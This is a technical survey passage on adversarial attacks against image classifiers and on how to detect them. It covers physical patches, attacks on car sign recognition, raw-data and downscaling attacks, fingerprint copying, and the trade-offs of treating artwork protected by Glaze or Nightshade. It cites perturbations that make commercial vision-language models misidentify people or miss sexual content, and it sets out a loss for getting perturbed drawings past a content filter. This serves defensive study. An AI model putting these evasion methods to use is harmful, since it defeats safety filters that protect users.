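Some attackers don't try to hide the perturbation. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a printable sticker that makes a classifier output a chosen label regardless of the rest of the scene. They trained it by pasting it onto random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusting it to raise the probability of that label. In their demonstration, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker on the table, the model classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

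The attacker doesn't need to know the scene, so anyone can download and print a finished patch. The patch must be larger to fool a classifier that wasn't used to train it, and it fooled a phone app from another developer only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Brown and colleagues point out that people who notice the patch may take it for art.

Patches can also hide people from detectors. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) cites a 2019 attack in which a printed patch 40 centimetres square, placed over the torso, cut YOLOv2's average precision for people (a combined measure of misses and false detections) from 100% to 25.5%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports success with patches 24 centimetres square. They worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, much closer than most surveillance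 cameras get.

Projected light can have a similar effect and leaves nothing behind. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), a triangle of light on a real scene led a model to describe a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink.

Results from further away are weaker. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs to mislead software that analyses aerial pictures. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 patches to measure which colours their printer could produce, and kept each design within that range. They also removed detail too fine for the camera to record, because a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide at 5.6 centimetres per pixel.

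Simulations by Shrestha and colleagues predicted a success rate of 12.1%, but a trial with printed decals found no detectable effect. The trial was too small to rule out the predicted rate, because it could only exclude rates above 13.3%. They also compared each decal with another optimised object of the same size, and found that much of the apparent success against object detectors came from having any object on the roof. Patch tests should therefore include a plain sticker of the same size for comparison.

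### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test of stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four car models. They computed the attacks on public sign-recognition models because carmakers don't publish their own.

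Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. But some functions of some cars failed every time, so the low average understates the risk to owners of those cars.

Other recent work suggests that attackers can do better. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success with printed patches in real scenes, though it tested them on object detectors, not complete commercial cars. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes a more systematic way to test patches and describes the evaluation of physical attacks as still limited.

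### Changing the raw data

An attacker who can access the raw values before the pipeline processes them, for example through malicious software on the device, can alter them. A user can do much the same by adding noise to a raw file, developing it with ordinary software and uploading the result as a normal photograph.

In the demosaicing example, the detector can't use noise ratio or correlation to find a perturbation added to the raw values. Suppose the attacker randomly raises or lowers every raw value of the daylight picture by 8 levels. The noise in the recorded green values rises from 1.8 to 8.2 levels. The software then computes each missing value by averaging four perturbed neighbours, so the computed values have half as much noise, 4.1 levels, and the correlation between adjacent values is 0.5. A clean picture has exactly the same ratio and correlation. When the attacker made the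 same change to the finished file, the correlation fell to 0.01.

The only remaining sign of the perturbation is the amount of noise, and a photograph taken at dusk can be just as noisy. An operator who knows the camera and can read its raw values has a better chance of detecting it, because a perturbation of 8 levels would look like read noise of over 300 electrons, while the example camera's read noise is 3 electrons.

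Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, showed that a raw perturbation can even be specific to one pipeline. They displayed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor, photographed them with an industrial camera and added noise to the raw data. Then they processed the data in four ways: with two hardware chips, the ARM Mali-C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, and with two simple software pipelines. The classifier was always a ResNet-101, tuned to the pipelines' output. The chips provide no gradients, so Phan and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate them. The attack minimises

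$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\sum_i L\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)$$

where *f* is the classifier behind the pipeline under attack, the *f*ᵢ are the same classifier behind the other pipelines, and *y* is the wrong label. The first term pushes *f* towards *y*, and the others keep the remaining predictions as they were. The table compares this with an ordinary attack that uses only the first term.

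| Pipeline under attack | Success there, specific attack | Errors behind other pipelines, specific attack | Errors behind other pipelines, ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 92.2% | 0–4.3% | 28.4–39.7% |
| ARM Mali-C71 | 93.8% | 0–4.8% | 14.5–34.3% |
| Demosaicing and smoothing | 97.3% | 0–4.7% | 18.9–94.3% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% | 0–4.8% | 23.3–40.4% |

An operator who has the raw data can look for attacks by developing every picture twice, with different pipelines, and comparing the labels. This should expose nearly all of the specific attacks and many of the ordinary ones. The two pipelines have to be quite different, because 94.3% of ordinary attacks on the pipeline with smoothing also caused errors with the pipeline without smoothing. An attacker who knows about the second pipeline can target both.

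Phan and colleagues also made attacks specific to one lens. They showed the perturbed pictures on a monitor and did not alter the raw data, so the camera traces were real. About 90% of the attacks worked through the intended lens, and fewer than 10% worked through the other lens.

### A different picture after shrinking

Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, exploited the fact that software usually shrinks a photograph before classifying it. If the software simply picks the nearest pixel each time, shrinking 2,800 by 1,800 pixels to 224 by 224 keeps about one pixel in 100. An attacker who controls those pixels controls the whole picture that the classifier receives, while a person looking at the full-size photograph still sees the original scene. Leaving out factors that adjust for image size, the attack looks for raw data *r*′ that minimise

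$$\|h(r')-h(r)\|^2+c\,\|\text{shrink}(h(r'))-T\|^2$$

The first term keeps the full-size photograph close to the original, and the second makes the shrunken copy look like the attacker's picture *T*.

With 100 altered raw files and a pipeline called OpenISP, the classifier gave every shrunken copy the label of *T*. The disguise was less reliable, because when the software used bicubic scaling, which blends neighbouring pixels, the average change slightly exceeded Li and Chen's own limit for two of the five target pictures.

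The classifier correctly labels the picture it receives, so a more robust classifier wouldn't help. Li and Chen found that smoothing the raw data with an average or median filter reduced the attack's success rate to zero, though they hadn't designed the attack to survive filtering. The simplest precaution is to use a scaling method that averages all the pixels. A reviewer should also look at both the shrunken copy and the original.

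### Copying a fingerprint into a finished file

Attacks on finished files still work against widely used models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues computed perturbations on public CLIP models and tested them on commercial vision-language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. In hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify people or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

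An attacker needs to copy a camera's fingerprint only when the picture comes from another camera or a generator, because a perturbed photograph from the expected camera still has that camera's fingerprint. The attacker estimates the fingerprint from photographs the camera's owner has posted and adds a scaled copy to the new picture. *On the Reliability of the PNU for Source Camera Identification Tasks* (2020) reports that a good copy takes at least 300 photographs. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, attackers can now use deep generative models for the same purpose.

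In *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen proposed the triangle test to detect such forgeries. The attacker's estimate of the fingerprint contains a little random noise from every photograph used to make it, and the forged picture inherits that noise. The examiner therefore compares the forged picture with a photograph that the attacker may have used. If the two share only the fingerprint, the correlation between their residuals should equal the product of each residual's correlation with the fingerprint. A higher correlation suggests that the attacker used that photograph to estimate the fingerprint.

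The daylight camera from the earlier examples, with 0.7 levels of fingerprint and 1.8 of other noise, shows when this works. With an ideal denoiser, a grey picture and an attacker who averaged 50 photographs, the expected correlation is 0.130 and the actual one is 0.147. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, chance moves a correlation by about 0.004, so the difference of 0.017 stands out. If the attacker averaged 300 photographs, the difference shrinks to 0.003, which is smaller than the chance variation. In a 12-megapixel picture, chance moves the correlation by only about 0.0003, so the examiner could detect the copy even with 300 photographs.

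The examiner also needs some of the attacker's source photographs. When it isn't known which photographs those were, a pooled version of the test combines the evidence from many candidates. *An Improved Statistic for the Pooled Triangle Test against PRNU-Copy Attack* (Barni, Santoyo García and Tondi, 2018) improved the pooled test by treating positive and negative deviations differently, since copying only raises the correlation. The gain was largest in the hard cases, with small pictures and many source photographs. Goljan and colleagues also describe a version that needs no source photographs, provided the examiner has at least two forged pictures with the same copied fingerprint.

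In *Countering the pooled triangle test for PRNU-based camera identification*, Barni, Nakano-Miyatake and colleagues (2018) showed that attackers can greatly reduce the pooled test's accuracy by estimating the fingerprint block by block, according to each block's variance.

The triangle test is better suited to a dispute over one picture and one camera than to an upload service. It does not show whether a genuine picture contains a perturbation.

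### Checks to add

| Attack | Can a camera-consistency test catch it? | Checks to add |
|---|---|---|
| Printed picture or perturbed object | No | Several views, video frames, depth |
| Patch | No | Patch detector, several views |
| Altered raw data | Sometimes, from the strength of the noise | Second pipeline, safer shrinking |
| Finished file with a copied fingerprint | Yes, unless the attacker also restores the other traces | Triangle test |

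An operator could photograph an object from three unrelated angles and raise an alarm if the labels differ. On Athalye and colleagues' figures, this check would catch the baseball at least 76% of the time and the turtle at least 44%. But false alarms would be a problem, because in their simulations the classifier was right about unperturbed objects in only 69% of random views on average. At that rate, all three labels would be right only about a third of the time. The check is more practical on a production line, where the operator can choose angles at which the classifier is reliable.

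A depth measurement can reveal that an apparent solid object is a flat print, but a stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing views from two neighbouring lenses, is not a safe check by itself. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on these cameras. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it appeared close enough to trigger automatic braking.

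**Video frames.** Wang and colleagues think the commercial cars resisted most attacks partly because they keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed every time the car could detect it. If the attack works 90% of the time and the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the sign stays hidden in only 12% of approaches. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. Over 20 chances, an attack that works 10% of the time would succeed at least once in 88% of approaches. So an operator has to decide whether missed signs or false ones are worse before choosing how to combine frames.

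**Patch detectors.** A patch occupies one small area of an image, so covering that area should restore the right label. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 36 overlapping masks, each 64 pixels square, are enough for at least one to cover any patch up to 32 pixels square. The operator can classify all 36 masked copies and investigate if one gets a different label. This will also flag some harmless images because a mask covers the main object. *PatchCleanser* (2021) presents a defence that works with any image classifier and has a mathematical guarantee against patches. Masking won't help much against a poster that replaces a whole sign or light that covers the entire object.

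An upload service usually receives one finished picture and can't get another from a different angle. Masking is the only check for attacks in the scene that the service can run on every upload, and it requires classifying each picture 37 times instead of once.

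## Paintings, drawings and other images no camera made

People upload illustrations, scanned sketches, comics, renders and screenshots as well as photographs. A test that requires camera traces will reject most of the images that aren't photographs, even when nobody has attacked them. Some kinds of art do carry camera traces, so the operator first needs to know which tests each kind is likely to fail.

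### Traces in four kinds of picture

The entries in this table are predictions, based on how people make each kind of picture.

| Picture | Fingerprint of a known camera | High-pass residual | One-class test trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a painting | Matches | Normal, or raised by canvas and brushwork | Accepts, if the test ignores content |
| Scan of a drawing | Doesn't match | Depends on the paper and the scanner | Probably rejects |
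| Digital drawing or render | Doesn't match | Zero in flat colour, very high in dithering | Rejects |
| Photograph edited into art | Weak match or none | Low after smoothing, high after added grain | Probably rejects |

A photograph of a painting carries the camera's fingerprint and demosaicing pattern, like any other photograph. The canvas weave leaves fine texture in the residual, much as gravel or fur would. SDAIE, the one-class detector that Zhong and colleagues trained on photographs, should accept most of these pictures because it scrambles the patches and filters out most of the scene.

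A scan has real sensor noise, but of a different kind from a camera's. Most flatbed scanners measure all three colours at every point, so their scans have no demosaicing pattern. *Forensic Scanner Identification Using Machine Learning* (2020) notes that scanned images also contain marks from whatever device printed the original. It cites earlier work that identified scanners by their sensor noise, and by dust and scratches.

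A scanner's pattern could help an operator recognise a scan. A flatbed scanner usually moves one row of sensor elements down the page, so each element's error repeats down a whole column of the picture. Suppose the pattern has a strength of 0.7 levels and the random noise 1.8, as in the daylight camera example. Averaging 3,000 rows of residual from blank paper leaves the pattern at 0.7 levels and cuts the random noise to 0.03. In a photograph, the fingerprint differs from row to row, so it averages away too. Scanners calibrate away part of their pattern, so the real gap will be smaller.

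A digital drawing has no sensor noise. A render usually has none either, though software that follows random paths of light leaves its own speckle. When a photograph is edited into art, light retouching may leave most of the camera sensor's fingerprint, while an "oil paint" filter that replaces each pixel with a common nearby colour will destroy nearly all of it.

### Drawing techniques that mislead the tests

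When an artist fills an area with one colour, every pixel there has the same value and the residual is zero. The formula for correlation with a fingerprint then divides zero by zero, so the software needs a rule for this case. A test that rejects only strong residuals will accept the drawing, but a one-class test will probably reject it because no photograph has so little noise.

**Hatching.** The high-pass filter that Schöttle and colleagues used predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours. For vertical black lines one pixel wide on white paper, the prediction for a pixel on a line is

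$$\tfrac12(0+0+255+255)-\tfrac14(255+255+255+255)=0$$

which is exactly right. If the artist draws the lines at 45 degrees instead, two of the diagonal neighbours are black and the other six neighbours are white. The prediction becomes 510 − 127.5 = 382.5, and the residual is −382.5. The attack on the patch of sky produced a residual of 12. Two drawings that differ only in the angle of their lines can therefore get very different scores. Software usually softens the edges of lines, which reduces the residual, and the filter's weighting gives busy areas little influence when most of the page is blank.

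Older software and some pixel artists use dithering to imitate grey with a chessboard of black and white pixels. For a black pixel, the predicted value is 510 and the actual value is 0. Weighting doesn't help because every pixel has equally varied neighbours. The correlation between adjacent values is −1, compared with 0.5 in the clean demosaicing example and about 0 after an attack.

Halftone printing produces shades from rows of small dots. A magazine may have 150 rows to the inch, so a scan at 300 pixels to the inch contains a pattern that repeats every two pixels, like the Bayer mosaic. If the rows line up with the pixel grid, a test that measures only the strength of that repetition could misclassify a printed picture as a camera's output. Printers normally rotate most of their dot screens, which moves the pattern's peaks elsewhere in the frequency spectrum.

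Illustrators often add noise to make a flat drawing look less sterile. Independent grain of 8 levels and random-sign noise of 8 levels, added to the same drawing, both have a typical residual of 12 levels and no correlation between neighbouring pixels. A detector that uses only those two measurements can't tell the artist's grain from an attack.

### The effect on the false-alarm rate

Suppose a service receives 10,000 uploads, of which 10% are non-photographic, and its detector rejects all of these. That adds 1,000 false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on photographs, the other 9,000 uploads produce 90 more, so the overall rate is

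$$0.9\times 1\% + 0.1\times 100\% = 10.9\%$$

If one upload is an attack and the detector has a 95% chance of catching it, about 1 alarm in 1,150 is real, compared with about 1 in 106 with photographs alone.

Lowering the false-alarm rate on photographs from 1% to 0.1% hardly helps, because the total falls only from 1,090 to 1,009 alarms per 10,000 uploads. At the 1% rate, a service with a million uploads a day would have about 109,000 alarms, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 900 hours of work a day.

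The assumed 10% is plausible. Even among web images whose metadata named a phone maker, von Stryk and Keuper removed 99,809 (9.6%) that appeared not to be photographs.

### A missing measurement

No published study appears to report how often a detector of ordinary adversarial perturbations rejects clean paintings, illustrations or renders, so the 100% in the example is an assumption. It is reasonable for a strict camera-consistency test but may be too high for a looser one.

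The available experiments don't fill the gap. *USAD* (2026) measures false alarms on clean images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made to resemble CIFAR-10. Its two statistics separated these images from PGD attacks of 4 levels almost perfectly. But both collections contain small photographs, and the method judges batches of images, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on a single watercolour.

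MNIST comes slightly closer, because its digits are scanned handwriting. Schöttle and colleagues set their detector's threshold on some of the digits and had no false alarms on others. This suggests that a detector can handle images without camera traces if its designer calibrates it on similar images, although digits are far more uniform than art.

A tester could make the missing measurement with existing collections. According to *Prompting without Panic* (2025), ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches in 1,000 categories, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic renditions in 200 categories. The tester would:

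1. Set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on photographs.
2. Run the detector on both art collections and on ImageNet-V2, which has 10,000 newer photographs.
3. Report the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of art.
4. Perturb the same pictures and measure the detection rate.

The photographs in ImageNet-V2 are the control. If the detector also rejects many of them, the problem may be resizing or compression, which would affect the art collections too.

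### Detectors of generated images on human art

The best evidence comes from a related task, distinguishing human art from AI-generated images. *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software and people could do this. The researchers collected 280 works directly from artists in seven styles: anime, cartoon, fantasy, oil or acrylic, photography, sketch and watercolour. They made 350 matching images with five generators.

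Three of the detectors, Hive, Optic and Illuminarty, are commercial services. The other two, DE-FAKE and DIRE, came from researchers. The table shows two versions of DIRE with different training. A false alarm is a human work that the detector called AI-generated.

| Detector | False alarms on human art | Generated images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0% | 3.2% |
| Optic | 24.5% | 1.2% |
| DIRE, version b | 25.4% | 66.9% |
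| DE-FAKE | 41.8% | 56.0% |
| Illuminarty | 67.4% | 4.7% |
| DIRE, version a | 99.3% | 0.9% |

Hive's result shows that a detector can accept human art without missing many generated images. The test used only 280 works, so Hive's true false-alarm rate could still be around 1%. The calculation also leaves out images the detector was unsure about, but Hive had very few of those.

Training data probably explains much of the difference. DIRE's training images were bedrooms, faces and ImageNet pictures, with little art. DE-FAKE was 92% accurate on pictures that one generator made from descriptions of everyday photographs, but only 50% accurate on pictures that the same generator made from descriptions of artworks.

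These rates don't transfer to a camera-consistency test. A detector of generated images may learn the marks a generator leaves, and a drawing can lack both those marks and camera traces. *Organic or Diffused* found no notable effect of art style on the detectors' performance, and one of its seven styles was photography. If missing camera traces had caused most of the errors, the detectors should have done better on photographs than on cartoons.

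Ha and colleagues then altered the generated images to see whether the detectors would still catch them. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.025 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 6 levels. They computed the adversarial perturbation against CLIP, not the detectors. The last column is for Glaze, a tool artists use to protect their work, run at high intensity.

| Detector | Unaltered | JPEG, quality 15 | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Glaze |
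|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 96.8% | 91.9% | 88.7% | 93.0% | 67.6% |
| Optic | 98.9% | 98.0% | 52.6% | 80.4% | 58.0% |
| Illuminarty | 95.3% | 93.2% | 61.4% | 94.3% | 89.2% |

Random noise did more damage to all three detectors than the adversarial perturbation did, probably because the attack transferred badly. An attacker with access to the detectors, or to good substitutes for them, should do much better.

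Glaze had less effect on the human works. At high intensity, it raised the false-alarm rate from 0% to 3.2% for Hive and from 24.5% to 33.6% for Optic, but lowered Illuminarty's from 67.4% to 56.9%. All three detectors missed more generated images when the noise was added, whereas noise should make a perturbation detector more likely to reject them.

Thirteen artists experienced at spotting generated images also wrongly flagged 20.8% of the human works as generated. They sometimes took artists' mistakes, such as a shadow that didn't quite match the window casting it, as signs of a generated image. An upload service should therefore ask its reviewers only whether the classifier's label is right, not whether a drawing looks authentic.

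### Perturbations that artists add

Artists use Glaze to stop image generators from learning to imitate their style. It adds a small computed change to a picture before the artist posts it. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe the method, which works roughly like this:

1. Choose a target style that is neither very close to the artist's own nor very far from it.
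2. Make a hidden copy of the picture, *x*<sub>T</sub>, in that style, keeping most of its colours and composition.
3. Change the original so that a neural network measures it as similar to the hidden copy, while a person sees almost no difference.

In symbols, the third step is

$$\min_\delta\;\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x_T)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,\,x+\delta)\le p$$

where Φ is the list of features the network extracts, *d* is the visible difference and *p* is the limit on it. A charcoal portrait might end up with features close to those of a colourful abstract painting. A generator trained on enough such pictures learns the wrong style for that artist.

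Nightshade applies the same idea to subjects. To protect a picture of a dog, the software generates a picture of something unrelated, such as a cat, and alters the dog picture so that its features move towards those of the cat picture. A generator trained on pictures altered this way may start to draw cats when someone asks for dogs, and the damage can spread to related words such as "wolf" and "puppy". For subjects with few training pictures, tens of altered images can have an effect.

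Both tools search for small changes in much the same way as an attack on a classifier does, but they target a model that someone may train later without the artist's permission. A Nightshade picture of a dog is meant to look like a dog to people and to standard classifiers, so an upload service would label it correctly and would protect nobody by rejecting it.

Many artists use these tools, both of which come from the University of Chicago. According to the LightShed project page, they have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total, but download counts don't measure how many protected pictures are in circulation. Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offers version 2.2 and says version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack.

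Even a perfect perturbation detector would therefore flag harmless pictures. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 non-photographic uploads in the earlier example carry Glaze or Nightshade, and one of all 10,000 uploads is an attack. The detector would flag 51 images, 50 of them from artists protecting their work.

### LightShed

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues showed in *LightShed* (2025) that software can find and remove this protection. They used the public tools to make protected pictures, then trained a network on the differences. The network suppresses a picture's content and outputs an estimate of the perturbation.

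To decide whether a picture is protected, LightShed computes the Shannon entropy of that estimate:

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the share of the estimate with value *v*. Suppose that for a clean picture, 99% of the estimate is 0 and the rest is split evenly between −1 and +1. The entropy is then about 0.09 bits. If a protected picture gives five values equally often, its entropy is about 2.3 bits. LightShed flags pictures above a threshold and subtracts the estimated perturbation from them.

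Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detects 99.98% of Nightshade images with no false alarms. This is very good evidence that a detector can recognise a perturbation without using camera traces, but much weaker evidence that LightShed would detect PGD or Carlini-Wagner noise. It learned from examples made with the protection tools and, like the supervised detectors described earlier, may miss noise from a method it hasn't seen.

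Martin and colleagues examined how LightShed responds to nine artworks, each in a clean version and three protected ones. Applying Nightshade and then Glaze made the perturbation easier to detect, and the network responded to the combination much as it did to Glaze alone. They also found that the two tools concentrate their changes along the picture's dominant directions instead of spreading them evenly like random noise. A high-pass test designed for independent noise may therefore detect less than expected. Nine works are too few to give reliable rates for different styles.

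Art style also seems to affect how well the perturbation can be removed. Martin and colleagues describe a method that adds random noise to a protected picture and then cleans it with an upscaling network. The method worked better on flat-shaded art than on heavily textured art, where brushstrokes can mask the perturbation.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that ordinary image-editing models can also remove protective perturbations. An operator who purifies uploads before classifying them should therefore use the purified copy only for classification. Publishing it in place of the original would remove the artist's protection.

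*Nightshade* (2023) points out that the tool still protects an artist's work if a company detects the altered pictures and leaves them out of its training data. The protection fails if the company instead removes the perturbation and trains on the pictures, which LightShed makes possible.

### Rejecting or exempting art

The simplest policy is to reject every image without camera traces. This is sensible on a production line, where a drawing should never arrive from the camera and is reason for an alarm if it does. The same policy produces the 1,090 false alarms in the example on a general upload service, and it blocks the pictures that an art site is meant to show.

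Exempting non-photographic images can cut the false alarms to 90, but attackers can then avoid the detector by making a perturbed image count as art.

One of von Stryk and Keuper's rules for cleaning their collection removed any file whose metadata lacked focal length, aperture, exposure time and ISO. The rule is reasonable for cleaning a dataset, but if a service used it to grant exemptions, an attacker could skip the test by deleting those four fields. Many ordinary photographs that have lost their metadata would also be exempt.

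Sorting images by their camera traces is even worse. A strong perturbation damages those traces, so the sorter might classify the attacked photograph as a drawing and exempt it. Attacks that did more damage would be more likely to escape detection this way.

A neural network that judges what the picture looks like is a better sorter, but the attacker can fool it along with the classifier. In the adaptive attack described earlier, a penalty for the detector's score kept the image below the rejection threshold. The attacker can replace it with a penalty for looking like a photograph:

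$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\Big(f(x')+\max\big(\tfrac12-a(x'),\,0\big)\Big)$$

Here *a*(*x*′) is the sorter's probability that the image is art. The new penalty is zero when that probability is at least one half. The attacker no longer has to preserve any camera traces, so fooling the sorter could well be easier than fooling the detector.

Someone who wants to get a forbidden drawing past a content filter can perturb the drawing without having to fool the sorter, because even a perfect sorter will exempt it. Attackers already have suitable tools, including the generators trained on paintings and comics. If the detector catches 95% of attacks on photographs but half of all attackers use the exemption, the overall detection rate falls to 47.5%, and it falls to zero if they all use it.

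An exemption for Glazed pictures has the same weakness, since anyone can download Glaze. An attacker could run a picture through it and then compute an attack on the result.

### Sorting, separate models and robust classifiers

The operator can sort images by type and still check all of them. Art needs different measurements as well as a different threshold, because a camera-consistency threshold high enough to accept dithering, which has a residual of 510, would also accept almost any perturbed drawing.

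A separate model for art could use the features that mislead a camera test. A flat area of 10,000 pixels in a clean drawing has 30,000 colour values and no stray ones. If a quiet Carlini-Wagner attack changes 2.5% of them by one level, about 750 become stray. The noise in a photograph would hide the same change. The test works only with lossless files, because JPEG compression leaves faint ripples around lines. An attacker who knows about the test can also put the noise only in textured areas.

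"Art" is too broad a category for one such model. Scanned watercolours, pixel art and renders with speckle have little in common, so the developer should calibrate each type separately. By the earlier rule of thumb, a 1% false-alarm rate takes about 10,000 calibration images per type. The training and calibration sets should include Glazed and Nightshaded works with their own labels, so the model can distinguish protection from other perturbations.

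Sorting mistakes can easily outweigh the gain. Suppose the camera test and the art model each have a 1% false-alarm rate on the right kind of image, and the sorter is 98% accurate. Given 9,000 photographs and 1,000 artworks, it will send 180 photographs to the art model and 20 artworks to the camera test. If both tests reject every missorted image, the service gets 200 false alarms from sorting and 98 others, compared with 100 if the sorter were perfect. Accepting an image when either test accepts it would remove many of these errors, but an attacker would then have to fool only the weaker test.

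For art, the service can skip the camera test and label the picture with a classifier trained to resist perturbations, so it doesn't need to know where the picture came from. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared many classifiers on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and suggests that adversarial training can improve accuracy on renditions and sketches. But many attacks will still succeed, since even the best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's 2021 comparison was robust on only 30% of images.

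The table compares these policies on the same 10,000 uploads, with a 1% false-alarm rate on photographs. Where it gives a range, the lower number is for a perfect sorter and the higher number is for one that is 98% accurate.

| Policy for non-photographic images | False alarms | What an attacker can try |
|---|---|---|
| Reject all | 1,090 | Fool the camera test |
| Exempt all | 90 to about 110 | Make any perturbed image count as art |
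| Sort, then use a separate art model | 100 to about 300 | Fool the sorter or the weaker model |
| Sort, then use a robust classifier | 90 to about 110 | Make the image count as art and fool the robust classifier |

The robust classifier is probably the best starting point for a general upload service, because it needs no new detector and rejects only the few artworks that the sorter mistakes for photographs. The service can send a picture to a reviewer when the robust and ordinary classifiers disagree and a wrong label would do real harm. An art model is worth adding once the operator has enough examples of each type to measure its false alarms. If that model recognises Glaze or Nightshade, the service should publish the file unchanged, check its label as usual and leave it out of any training data.
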